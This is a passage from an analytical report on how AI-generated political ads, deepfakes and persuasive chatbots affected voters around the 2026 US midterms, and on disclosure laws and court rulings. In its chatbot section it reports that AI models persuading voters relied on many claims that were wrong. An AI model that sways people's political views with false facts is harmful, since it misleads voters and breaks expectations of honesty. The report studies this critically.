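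Party labels also matter. In Kalla and Broockman's review, campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures, which have no party labels, by an average of 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party, the average effect was 4.5 points. The evidence for primaries is weaker because the confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero, although Kalla and Broockman describe the effects there as clear.

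There was no presidential race in 2026, so AI-generated ads are best compared with ordinary ads for Congress and governor. In surveys, those ads moved voters by one or two points each, measured immediately after viewing. A synthetic video of an obscure House candidate probably had more room to change opinions than one of James Talarico in the heavily advertised Texas Senate race.

### How large a study has to be

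The sample sizes given earlier for survey experiments come from a formula for the standard error of the difference in support between two groups. If each group has *n* people and a share *p* of people support the candidate, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because random error is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives the formula for the minimum detectable effect:

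minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With support at 50% and 1,000 people in each group, this comes to 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. Rearranging the formula gives the group size needed to detect an effect of size *d*:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a one-point effect, *d* is 0.01, so *n* is 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0001, or 39,200 people in each group. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

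| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a true one-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 7% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 29% |
| 39,200 | 1.0 point | 80% |
| 157,000 | 0.5 points | over 99% |

Researchers can detect smaller effects by asking people about their party and past votes before showing them anything. If the answers explain three-quarters of the variation in vote choice, the minimum detectable effect halves, to about 3.1 points with 1,000 people per group. That is still larger than the average ad's effect in any of the three sets of Swayable tests.

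Comparing an AI-generated ad with an ordinary one is even harder. If the ordinary ad moves voters by one point and the AI version by one and a half, detecting the half-point difference takes about 157,000 people per group without such adjustments.

Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 1,000 people per group, a measured difference must be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is one point, any significant result will therefore overstate it at least fourfold, and about one in nine will be in the wrong direction. Coppock and colleagues noticed the same problem in their weekly data. If they had published only the significant results on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, although the ads helped slightly on average.

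A study that finds no significant effect can still rule out effects above a certain size. Aggarwal and colleagues studied nearly 2 million people, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.12 points. They could show that Acronym's ads had changed average turnout by less than a third of a point in either direction, which is good evidence that the average effect was negligible. A survey experiment with 1,000 people per group that measured a difference of exactly zero would have a confidence interval from −4.4 to 4.4 points. It would rule out an enormous effect, but the ad could still be twice as persuasive as an ordinary one.

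## Experiments that tested AI-made ads and deepfakes

No randomised test of an ad that ran in the 2026 midterms appears to be public. Campaigns and outside groups may well have tested their ads this way and kept the results private. The direct evidence comes from ads and videos that researchers, consultants and technology funders made for experiments.

Experiments on AI-made ads and deepfakes measure different things depending on what the comparison group saw. Comparing an AI-generated ad with no ad tests whether the ad persuades people. Comparing it with a human-made ad that has the same message measures how using AI changes the ad's effect. Comparing a deepfake with a true clip, or with a written version of the same false story, tests whether fabricated video is especially influential.

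### AI-made ads against no ad

The largest published trial dates from August 2024. Higher Ground Labs, which funds technology for Democratic campaigns, had several agencies make short video and image ads about abortion to win votes in the presidential race. The agencies followed four sets of instructions, each calling for more AI than the last. Researchers tested 15 ads against a placebo on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports that the AI-assisted ads sometimes matched human-made ones. The ads performed better as the agencies used more AI, and viewers did not react against it.

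If the researchers divided respondents evenly, about 2,370 people saw each ad. By the formula in the previous section, a trial with groups of that size can reliably detect effects as small as about 4 points, or perhaps 2 points after adjusting for respondents' earlier views. The average presidential ad in 2020 moved vote choice by 0.8 points, so the trial had little chance of showing that any single ad worked. AI-assisted ads that "matched" human-made ones may have differed from them by too little for the trial to detect.

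The evidence that using more AI led to better results is also weak. Each set of instructions produced only about four ads, and ordinary ads vary enough in their effects that one strong ad could raise a small group's average. Higher Ground Labs partly credits teams with more AI expertise, but agencies that master new tools quickly may be better at making ads anyway. The organisation also promotes AI to progressive campaigns, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

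The trial's finding of no backlash is more solid, because it is based on all the AI-assisted ads combined. If AI had reduced the ads' effect by two or three points, a trial of this size would probably have detected it. But the agencies used tools from mid-2024, and Higher Ground Labs noted that new ones had come out even before it published. The trial therefore provides little evidence about ads like the fully synthetic ones of 2026.

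### AI-made ads against human-made ones

In September 2026, the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections published *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026). The article describes a study by two Syracuse University professors and the market research firm Ipsos, and acknowledges that the study tested commercial ads, not political ones.

The researchers took ten commercials for brands such as Cheerios, Visa and Old Navy, all made before 2021 to rule out AI use. They had AI make a new ad for each brand from the same brief, the document that sets out what an ad should say and achieve. Ipsos then tested the 20 ads on 3,000 Americans. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that the human-made ads scored an average of 11 points above Ipsos' benchmark for short-term sales impact, and the AI ads 5 points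 below it. If the benchmark is 100, the scores are 111 and 95, which gives the 14% gap in Greenwood's article. Greenwood also reports a 17% gap in the ads' long-term value to the brand.

Viewers could not tell the AI ads from the human-made ones. According to the university, 13% of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, and the same share of those who saw a human-made ad suspected the same. (Greenwood puts the share who recognised an AI ad at 25%.) Prejudice against AI therefore can't explain much of the gap. The AI ads were probably just weaker. They did best with plain product messages and did poorly with storytelling and emotion.

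The result may well not apply to political ads. In this study AI created the entire ad, including the concept, while political consultants presumably still decide what most of their ads say and use AI for the pictures and voices. The study also measured predicted sales rather than votes. When Hewitt and colleagues tested hundreds of political ads, production quality did not consistently predict how many votes an ad would win. The study compared only ten pairs of ads, and neither account of it gives a margin of error.

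Another commercial experiment suggests the opposite. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw a human-made ad beside one written by GPT-5, Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 and chose the one they preferred. The paper's full title claims "persuasion superiority" for the AI ads, but people can prefer an ad without being persuaded by it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* makes this point about earlier research on AI-written messages, much of which measured how people rated a message rather than whether it changed their minds.

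The fairest comparison of AI and human versions of a political ad comes from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. Its researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate from the same script, and used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions in one. Different respondents saw each version with or without a notice about AI and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval of the message fell sharply when the notice appeared, even on the version without AI. The article gives neither the sample size nor a comparison of how the two versions scored.

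FiftyPlusOne cited this study to argue that AI ads may backfire. On this view, a synthetic video of James Talarico singing about transgender children could make voters more sceptical of the claim behind it, and of later ads that make the same claim more credibly. The study supports that argument only weakly, because it found that people trust an ad less after reading that AI made it, not that a synthetic voice and face reduce their trust.

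Two firms that work for campaigns, Grow Progress and Trilogy Interactive, tested the effect of the narrator's voice alone. They made eight ads about prescription drugs and abortion, half with human narrators and half with AI narrators, and kept the video the same within each topic. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* calls the findings "a promising springboard", which is encouraging but comes from a company with something to sell. The design is good, though, and an independent team could repeat it cheaply with complete ads.

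### Deepfakes against true clips and text

*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic videos with real ones. Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance, showed each person one of four videos, and then asked again. Two videos were real, one for the measure and one against it. Students had made a synthetic counterpart of each with publicly available tools. Opinions changed by similar amounts after the real and synthetic videos, and the difference was not statistically significant.

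The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that deepfakes influenced potential voters as effectively as real media. Everyone watched a video, so there is no way to know how many people would have changed their answers without one, as some people always do when they answer the same question twice. The team also measured how far each person moved but not in which direction, so a viewer who switched to the other side out of irritation with the video counted the same as one who was persuaded by it. The results could have looked much the same if none of the four videos had persuaded anyone.

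The study was also small, with about 316 people watching each type of video. A simple comparison of yes-or-no votes could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Even after adjusting for people's earlier views, the study probably could not detect differences as small as those between ordinary ads.

Its evidence on detection is stronger. Only 16.4% of the people who watched a synthetic video identified it as synthetic, and 58.7% thought it was real. People who described themselves as extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those not at all familiar. However, the speakers were discussing a dull, invented policy, and viewers have more reason to be suspicious when a well-known politician says something outrageous.

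In the Elizabeth Warren experiment described earlier, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, a deepfake video of an invented scandal deceived no more people than a text version did. The team ran this experiment and another in the autumn of 2020, with 5,724 people in all. According to WashU, the results suggest that people are more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflects badly on their own party, whatever the evidence.

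If that pattern held in 2026, Republicans were the most willing to believe a deepfake of Talarico, and few of them were going to vote for him anyway. A deepfake could then have deceived millions of viewers but changed very few votes. It might still have raised turnout or donations among those who believed it, but the Warren experiment did not measure either.

Other studies disagree about whether video has an advantage. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites two experiments in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text or as text with photographs. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* reports a conflicting result from a July 2026 experiment that was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan before collecting data. They compared an AI-generated video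 with a short text, a long text and a long text with AI images, and the video did not perform as they had expected. The experiment used much newer tools than were available in 2020, so the crude quality of early deepfakes is probably not the only reason that video has failed to beat text.

The evidence is better that deepfakes can damage the people they show. In two experiments described in the same review, deepfakes worsened viewers' opinions of the politician shown. Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a politician appear to make disrespectful remarks, and Hameleers and colleagues used invented statements that clashed with the politician's known views. Neither result shows that video did more harm than the same false quotation would have done in print. The 2026 ads also tended to exaggerate candidates' existing positions. Such fakes are easier to believe than ones that contradict a candidate's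 record, but they tell viewers less that is new.

### When viewers know the video is fake

A deepfake can influence people who don't believe it. In the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, viewers thought less of the politician even though they did not find the video credible. The *Communication Research* study mentioned earlier found the same effect among people who suspected the clips were fake.

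*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of someone who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some of them first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The confession still influenced people who had read the warning.

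The samples were small, so the exact size of the influence is uncertain, though three experiments with similar results are more convincing than one. Viewers also presumably knew nothing else about the person in the video. Voters who have followed a Senate race for months have many other reasons for their opinion of a candidate, so a video they know is fake would probably influence them less.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports on a larger experiment, in which almost 1,000 people watched a deepfake connected with an alleged witness. A warning raised their ratings of how fake the video was by about 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), but lowered their ratings of how reliable its information was by only about 0.5. Many viewers seem to have accepted that the footage was synthetic without fully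 discounting what they had heard in it.

Some of the midterm ads could reasonably change votes even among viewers who knew the footage was synthetic. The first Talarico deepfake showed him reciting posts he had really written, so those viewers could still learn something true about him. Any effect would come from the posts, and an ordinary ad with the text on screen might have worked just as well. If an ad's wording is invented or altered, however, a viewer who knows the footage is fake but trusts the words ends up believing something false.

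### Whether AI ads hurt the campaigns that use them

People say they dislike AI in campaigns, but experiments have found little sign that they punish parties for it. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, studied more than 7,600 Americans. Respondents disapproved of deceptive uses of AI, yet parties that used AI this way did not become significantly less popular. Party loyalty is a plausible reason, since voters who disapprove of a deepfake are unlikely to switch parties because of it.

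Party loyalty also affects how people judge campaigns' use of AI. In a study described in the University at Albany's *Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026), Seulki Lee-Geiller found that people's views of election fairness and trust depend on which party they believe is using AI. A survey that asks about AI in campaigns without naming a party would therefore tend to overstate the backlash a campaign should expect from its own supporters.

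*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants imagined that either a human campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue they cared about. In some versions, the campaigner or chatbot was trying to change their minds and adapted its arguments to what they said. Participants reacted worse to chatbots than to humans, and worse when the contact was meant to persuade them. But they were judging a description of an imagined conversation, and the use of AI was one of the few facts they had. Someone watching a television ad also has a candidate, a party and an issue to think about, and may not notice the AI at all.

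The clearest backlash came in a 2024 experiment at New York University, and it depended on labels. Brennen, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that a label on an attack ad hurt the attacker, whereas viewers of an unlabelled ad rated the attacker and the target about equally. Respondents who saw no label mentioning AI mostly attributed what they saw to things like video editing. Of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October 2026, 73% were unlabelled, so most of the sponsors probably had little to fear from this kind of backlash.

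### AI-written messages and chatbots

In December 2025 *Nature* and *Science* published some of the strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions, from large studies of conversations with chatbots rather than ads. A chatbot changed voters' positions at about four times the rate of television ads, according to Ynet's *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show*.

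The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, included an American experiment with about 2,300 people before the 2024 election. Particle's *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved potential Trump voters about four times as much as a typical ad. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger shifts of around ten points. Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had about their own candidates, which would fit the finding that ads have more effect when voters know less.

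The *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain, across some 700 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model or read a fixed message that a model had written, and rated their agreement again. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on this scale still opposes the position, though less strongly, so a ten-point shift does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed their vote.

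*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also have sizeable effects on political behaviour. This makes it less likely that participants whose stated opinions shifted were just saying what researchers wanted to hear.

A chatbot can find out why someone disagrees and respond to that objection, while a 30-second ad has to make the same case to everyone who sees it. A chatbot also has time for more than one or two claims. In the *Nature* and *Science* studies, arguments that relied on facts worked best, although many of the supposed facts were wrong.

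*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which 12,988 people were assigned to talk with a chatbot, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making a political argument, or receive a placebo. On immigration, every chatbot tested was more persuasive than the video. The experiment couldn't make the same comparison for the minimum wage because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a conversation. A human volunteer typing replies might also have been more persuasive than the video, and a video of an AI-generated advocate might have been no more persuasive than the human one.

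It is less clear that AI makes one-way messages more persuasive. AI-written text can change people's views on policy (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*), and labelling it as AI-generated does not seem to weaken the effect (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive when tailored to each reader than when generic, although campaigns hope to gain more by tailoring them.

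Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the results for chatbots. The *Science* study was very large, so it is stronger evidence on whether AI conversations can persuade people. It is less certain how much of the effect comes from the back-and-forth and how much from the amount of argument. The result on tailoring matters more for ads. AI lets a campaign cheaply produce a hundred versions of an ad for a hundred kinds of voter, but the campaign gains little if those versions persuade no better than one good ad.

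Almost all the AI ads that sponsors paid for in 2026 were one-way videos, so the chatbot results are a poor guide to their effects. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that some campaigns were experimenting with AI text conversations, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI ads would not include these texts. If AI changed many minds in the midterms, it may have done so through these uncounted conversations.

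### What happens outside the survey

In nearly all of these experiments, participants agreed to watch or read what the researchers gave them. As with ordinary ads, much of the effect disappears outside the survey, because voters miss the ad, ignore it or forget it.

The table uses the example of an ad that moves vote choice by 1.5 points in a survey. The percentages are made up, and one set is pessimistic while the other is generous.

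| Step | Pessimistic | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Effect measured just after viewing | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Share of voters the ad reaches | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those who pay attention | 25% | 75% |
| Share of the effect that lasts until they vote | 10% | 50% |
| Effect on the election | 0.0075 points | 0.45 points |
| Extra supporters among 3 million voters | 225 | 13,500 |

The generous result is 60 times the pessimistic one, although the ad is equally persuasive in both cases. Even if an experiment showed that an AI version of the ad was 20% better than the human-made version, that difference would matter far less than how many people saw the ad and how soon before the election they saw it.

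Persuasion researchers know that political ads can have much smaller effects in the field than in surveys. One immigration video moved support for a policy by 16 points in a survey (95% confidence interval 13 to 18). *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who were asked what share of that effect would remain if people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad and answered a day later. The lowest example in the question was 1%, or 0.16 points. Hewitt and colleagues arrived at about the same ratio of field to survey effects for ordinary political ads.

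Chatbots may lose even more of their effect outside a survey, because a conversation takes more effort than seeing a television ad. Voters have to reply several times to a machine designed to change their mind, and the people most willing to do that may already agree with its position. Experiments that pay people to take part measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a conversation has started, but not how many voters would start one.

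Survey experiments can also understate an ad's effect. Participants usually see an ad once, while voters in a contested state may see it many times, hear about it on the news and get it from a friend. By the autumn, participants may also have already seen the ad at home or heard the same attack. If that had already changed their minds, seeing the ad again would have little effect, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the ad did not work.

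Forced viewing is also a problem when researchers compare AI ads with ordinary ones. Online, people may be more likely to stop and watch a strange AI video, or to scroll past one that looks poorly made. An experiment that makes everyone watch both ads to the end removes these differences, so two ads could score the same in a survey even if one reached ten times as many people online.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of synthetic images, found that most deepfakes reached only small audiences and that the accounts that posted the most tended to have few followers. Highly realistic fabricated images were fairly rare, but they drew more engagement than most other kinds of political deepfake. If video ads follow the same pattern, the average AI ad reaches fewer people than researchers assume in survey experiments, while a few convincing ones spread far beyond the audience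 their sponsors paid to reach.

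## Disclosure laws and what labels do to viewers

Campaigns could lawfully run many AI-generated ads in 2026 without telling viewers that they had used AI. No general federal rule required a label, and state laws had large gaps even before federal judges blocked some of those laws. In experiments, labels make viewers more sceptical but often leave much of a message's influence intact.

### Federal rules and platform rules

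The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, considered a rule on deceptive AI ads after the advocacy group Public Citizen asked for one in 2023. In September 2024 it declined to write a rule and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies regardless of the technology used. That ban binds candidates and their agents, so it does little to restrict outside groups, and it does not require anyone to label an ad.

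In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, proposed requiring television and radio stations to tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-generated material. The proposal did not cover streaming services or social media and did not become a rule before the midterms. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (September 2026), Shapanka warned campaigns and AI developers that without federal rules they faced outdated laws written for other problems.

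In November 2023, Google began requiring political advertisers to declare realistic synthetic or altered material, and Meta did the same in January 2024. Both companies exempt trivial edits such as colour correction. They rely on advertisers to be honest, and outsiders can't easily check compliance. The rules don't apply to broadcast television.

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). If other courts agree, platforms' labelling will stay largely voluntary unless Congress acts.

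### What state laws required

By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Stefani Langehennig's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even with a label. Most of the 31 states passed their laws in 2024 or later. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* had counted only 28 states with such laws in January.

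Other counts differ by a state or two, partly because the laws are hard to classify. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as having a ban, although the Oregon case described below is about a missing label.

Kansas and Missouri had no disclosure rule when AI-generated ads aired in the Kansas Senate race and a Missouri House race (Higginbotham, 2026, *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*). In Massachusetts, bills from the state House stalled in the state Senate (Curi and Deehan, 2026, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*).

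State laws differ on which ads need a label. Some require one whenever an ad contains AI-generated or altered material, according to MultiState. Michigan requires one only for deceptive uses, and most states with laws have taken that narrower approach. Typically, a label is required only if the footage is realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events happened, and many laws explicitly exempt satire. An obvious cartoon or an AI-made street scene behind a narrator would usually need no label, but many cases are less clear. In *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, Hermani (2026) reports that AI-generated ads in Michigan, including one with a fist fight between candidates, have tested the state's law.

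Time limits create another gap. Most laws that have one apply only in the 90 days before an election, a period that began on August 5 for the 2026 general election. Texas' ban covers only the last 30 days, from October 4. The Republican Senate committee released its synthetic video of James Talarico in March, about seven months before the Texas period.

Louisiana's 2026 law on campaign ads does not cover candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no warning there. Many of the year's best-known AI ads were about congressional candidates.

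Penalties range from small fines to years in prison. The table adds details on Alabama from Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker*, on Hawaii from The Federalist's *In a big win for free speech, judge blocks Hawaii law* (2026), and on Oregon from VanderHart's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026).

| State | What the law covers | Does a label satisfy it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
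| Alabama | Deceptive AI media that falsely depict someone and aim to influence an election | Yes | Misdemeanour for a first offence, felony after that |
| Hawaii (struck down in January 2026) | Deceptive ads spread in reckless disregard of harm to a candidate or effects on voters | Yes | $1,000 and 30 days in jail for a first offence |
| Louisiana | Ads that falsely depict state or local candidates | Yes | $2,000 and two years in prison |
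| Maryland | Realistic fakes intended to influence voters | No | $5,000 and five years in prison |
| Oregon | Realistic depictions of things that did not happen | Yes | $10,000 |

Maryland's penalty is the heaviest of the five, but a conviction there is probably hard to get. Prosecutors have to show that someone knowingly or recklessly produced materially false information, with an intent such as influencing a vote, and that the person caused or intended harm. The law does not define harm, and misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically count as harm.

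An unlabelled ad was therefore not necessarily illegal. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, linked the high share of unlabelled AI ads to the patchwork of state laws. Nobody has worked out how many of the ads broke a state law.

### Free speech and the courts

Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than that reason requires. Judges have readily accepted that states have good reason to protect elections, but the deepfake laws have failed in court because they restricted too much speech.

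California's AB 2839 banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 120 days before an election. Its challengers included the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. Judge John Mendez struck the law down on August 29, 2025, finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes arguably threaten elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025).

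A ruling in Hawaii five months later threatens labelling laws more directly, because it struck down a law that allowed deceptive ads if they carried a disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported that Judge Shanlyn Park held the law, Act 191, unconstitutional. The Babylon Bee was again a plaintiff, and Park wrote that a disclaimer "would kill the joke" if it were required on parody or satire.

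Montana's case began with printed flyers in which a political committee, Accountability in State Government, had altered photographs of legislative candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, and the committee sued. Montana's law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated depictions within 60 days of an election if they are meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

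Just before the court hearing, the regulator conceded that the flyers were satire and promised to drop the complaints, according to HLLI, the legal group representing the committee. Judge Susan Watters let the case continue. On September 16 she found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains. Her preliminary order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else. The committee and Bartel were free to run the ads they had planned for the autumn, according to Lutey (2026) in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

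Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes remains in effect, without a ruling so far on whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The social media company X has also sued. In September the state asked a judge to dismiss that case, arguing that X had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

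Supporters say labels are a small burden on campaigns. Gail Pellerin, who wrote California's AB 2839, told reporters that creators of parody only had to "mark that video as digitally altered", according to the Free Speech Center's *Calif. laws cracking down on election deepfakes by AI face legal challenges*. In Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*, one of the Montana candidates defended that state's law, saying that the mailer was false and that anyone who dislikes the law should try to change it rather than break it.

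Opponents reply that a compelled label changes the message and that vague standards let politicians use the law against their critics. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) add, in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, that a dishonest campaign can tell the same lie with another tool if a state defines AI narrowly, but that a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing.

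The free-speech objection is strongest for satire and weaker for a realistic AI-generated video of a candidate confessing to a bribe, where a label gives viewers important information without removing the video. A state could reduce the risk of viewpoint discrimination by requiring labels on every use of AI, flattering or not. But that would compel far more speech, including many labels on harmless background footage, and a court might object to that too.

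### The investigation of Jonathan Lockwood

Oregon's law shows how a disclosure rule works when someone complains. Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide who ran in the May 2026 Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District, posted unlabeled AI-generated videos on Facebook. In one, the Democratic incumbent, Janelle Bynum, hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menace terrified children in an apparent Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red and Bynum has claws. By July, the second video had more than 300,000 views.

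On May 15, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in a neighbouring district, asked the state to investigate. If officials conclude that Lockwood broke the law, they have to take the case to court, where a judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000. VanderHart notes that the 2024 law had not been tested before 2026.

The case may depend on whether a reasonable person would believe that the videos showed real events. Lockwood denies breaking the law and has pointed to its exemption for satire and parody. He seems to have the better argument, based on published descriptions of the videos. Commenters quickly identified both as AI-generated, and few people would think that footage of a governor with demonic eyes was real.

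The state was still investigating on July 9, long after Lockwood had lost the primary, and no outcome appears to have been reported since. In October a new complaint raised "another possible test case" (OPB, *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?*, 2026). This suggests the law's reach was still unsettled two weeks before the general election.

The October complaint was about a photograph of Julia Brim-Edwards, a candidate for chair of Multnomah County, that a committee opposing her had posted. It made her look older, paler and grimmer than in the television interview it seemed to come from. According to the file's metadata, it was "made with Google AI". A donor to the committee said a volunteer had told her it came from Photoshop. The committee took the picture off its website after a reporter called, but it was still on Instagram the next day.

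The altered photograph fits Oregon's definition better than the Satanic ritual does because viewers could easily take it for real, but it is also much easier to miss. A rule that depends on complaints will tend to catch outrageous videos, which are the most likely to qualify as satire.

Even a successful case would come too late for many voters. Lockwood's primary was over within days of the complaint. A fine might deter the next candidate, but according to the R Street Institute's *AI and Elections*, the deterrent effect of these laws is nearly impossible to measure while they are so new.

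### What labels change

A 2024 New York University experiment tested the labels that Michigan and Florida require. Scott Brennen's team showed online participants two ads for fictional candidates running for county commission in real districts. The ads carried one of the two states' labels or none, and the candidates appeared as Republicans, Democrats or neither. Participants rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ads' accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag them.

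Florida's label said that generative AI had made all or part of the video. Michigan's described the video as "manipulated by technical means" and showing speech or conduct that did not occur, without mentioning AI. Brennen told Marketplace that responses to the two labels differed considerably, and suspected that viewers inferred a lot from the word "manipulated."

Labels lowered people's ratings of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no party. Ratings of the other party's candidates did not fall, probably because they were already low. Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small" and said this was partly because many viewers never noticed the label. He thought labels could still matter in turnout and fundraising ads, which campaigns aim at their own supporters.

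The most awkward result for supporters of labelling laws came from the attack ad. The label hurt the attacker but did not change ratings of the candidate under attack, so it did not repair any damage to the target. In a two-candidate race, the target might still gain because voters would think less of the opponent. But outside groups pay for many attack ads, and viewers may not blame a candidate for an ad someone else made. The experiment also used invented candidates, so nobody had a settled opinion of them.

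In an April 2025 presentation to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Kuckuk (2025) summarised the research similarly, saying that the effects are small, wording matters, and it isn't clear that labels work.

A 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, which Langehennig describes, tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. People who saw labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to change how willing people were to share or otherwise engage with it.

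Labels can also make people doubt true information. In another *PNAS Nexus* study, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, and this can happen with accurate information too. In the political consultants' experiment described earlier, a notice about AI lowered approval even of the ad that a human had made. Viewers seem to treat the notice partly as a general warning that something is wrong.

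Their scepticism often doesn't extend to the message itself. Labelling written policy arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and a deepfake confession still influenced people who had read a warning about it. A label tells viewers how an ad was made, which they may reasonably decide has little to do with whether its claim is true. A notice that a candidate never spoke the words in an ad would address the claim directly. It might work better, but it would be harder to defend in court when the words were a real quotation, as in the first Talarico video.

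### Could labels explain weak effects?

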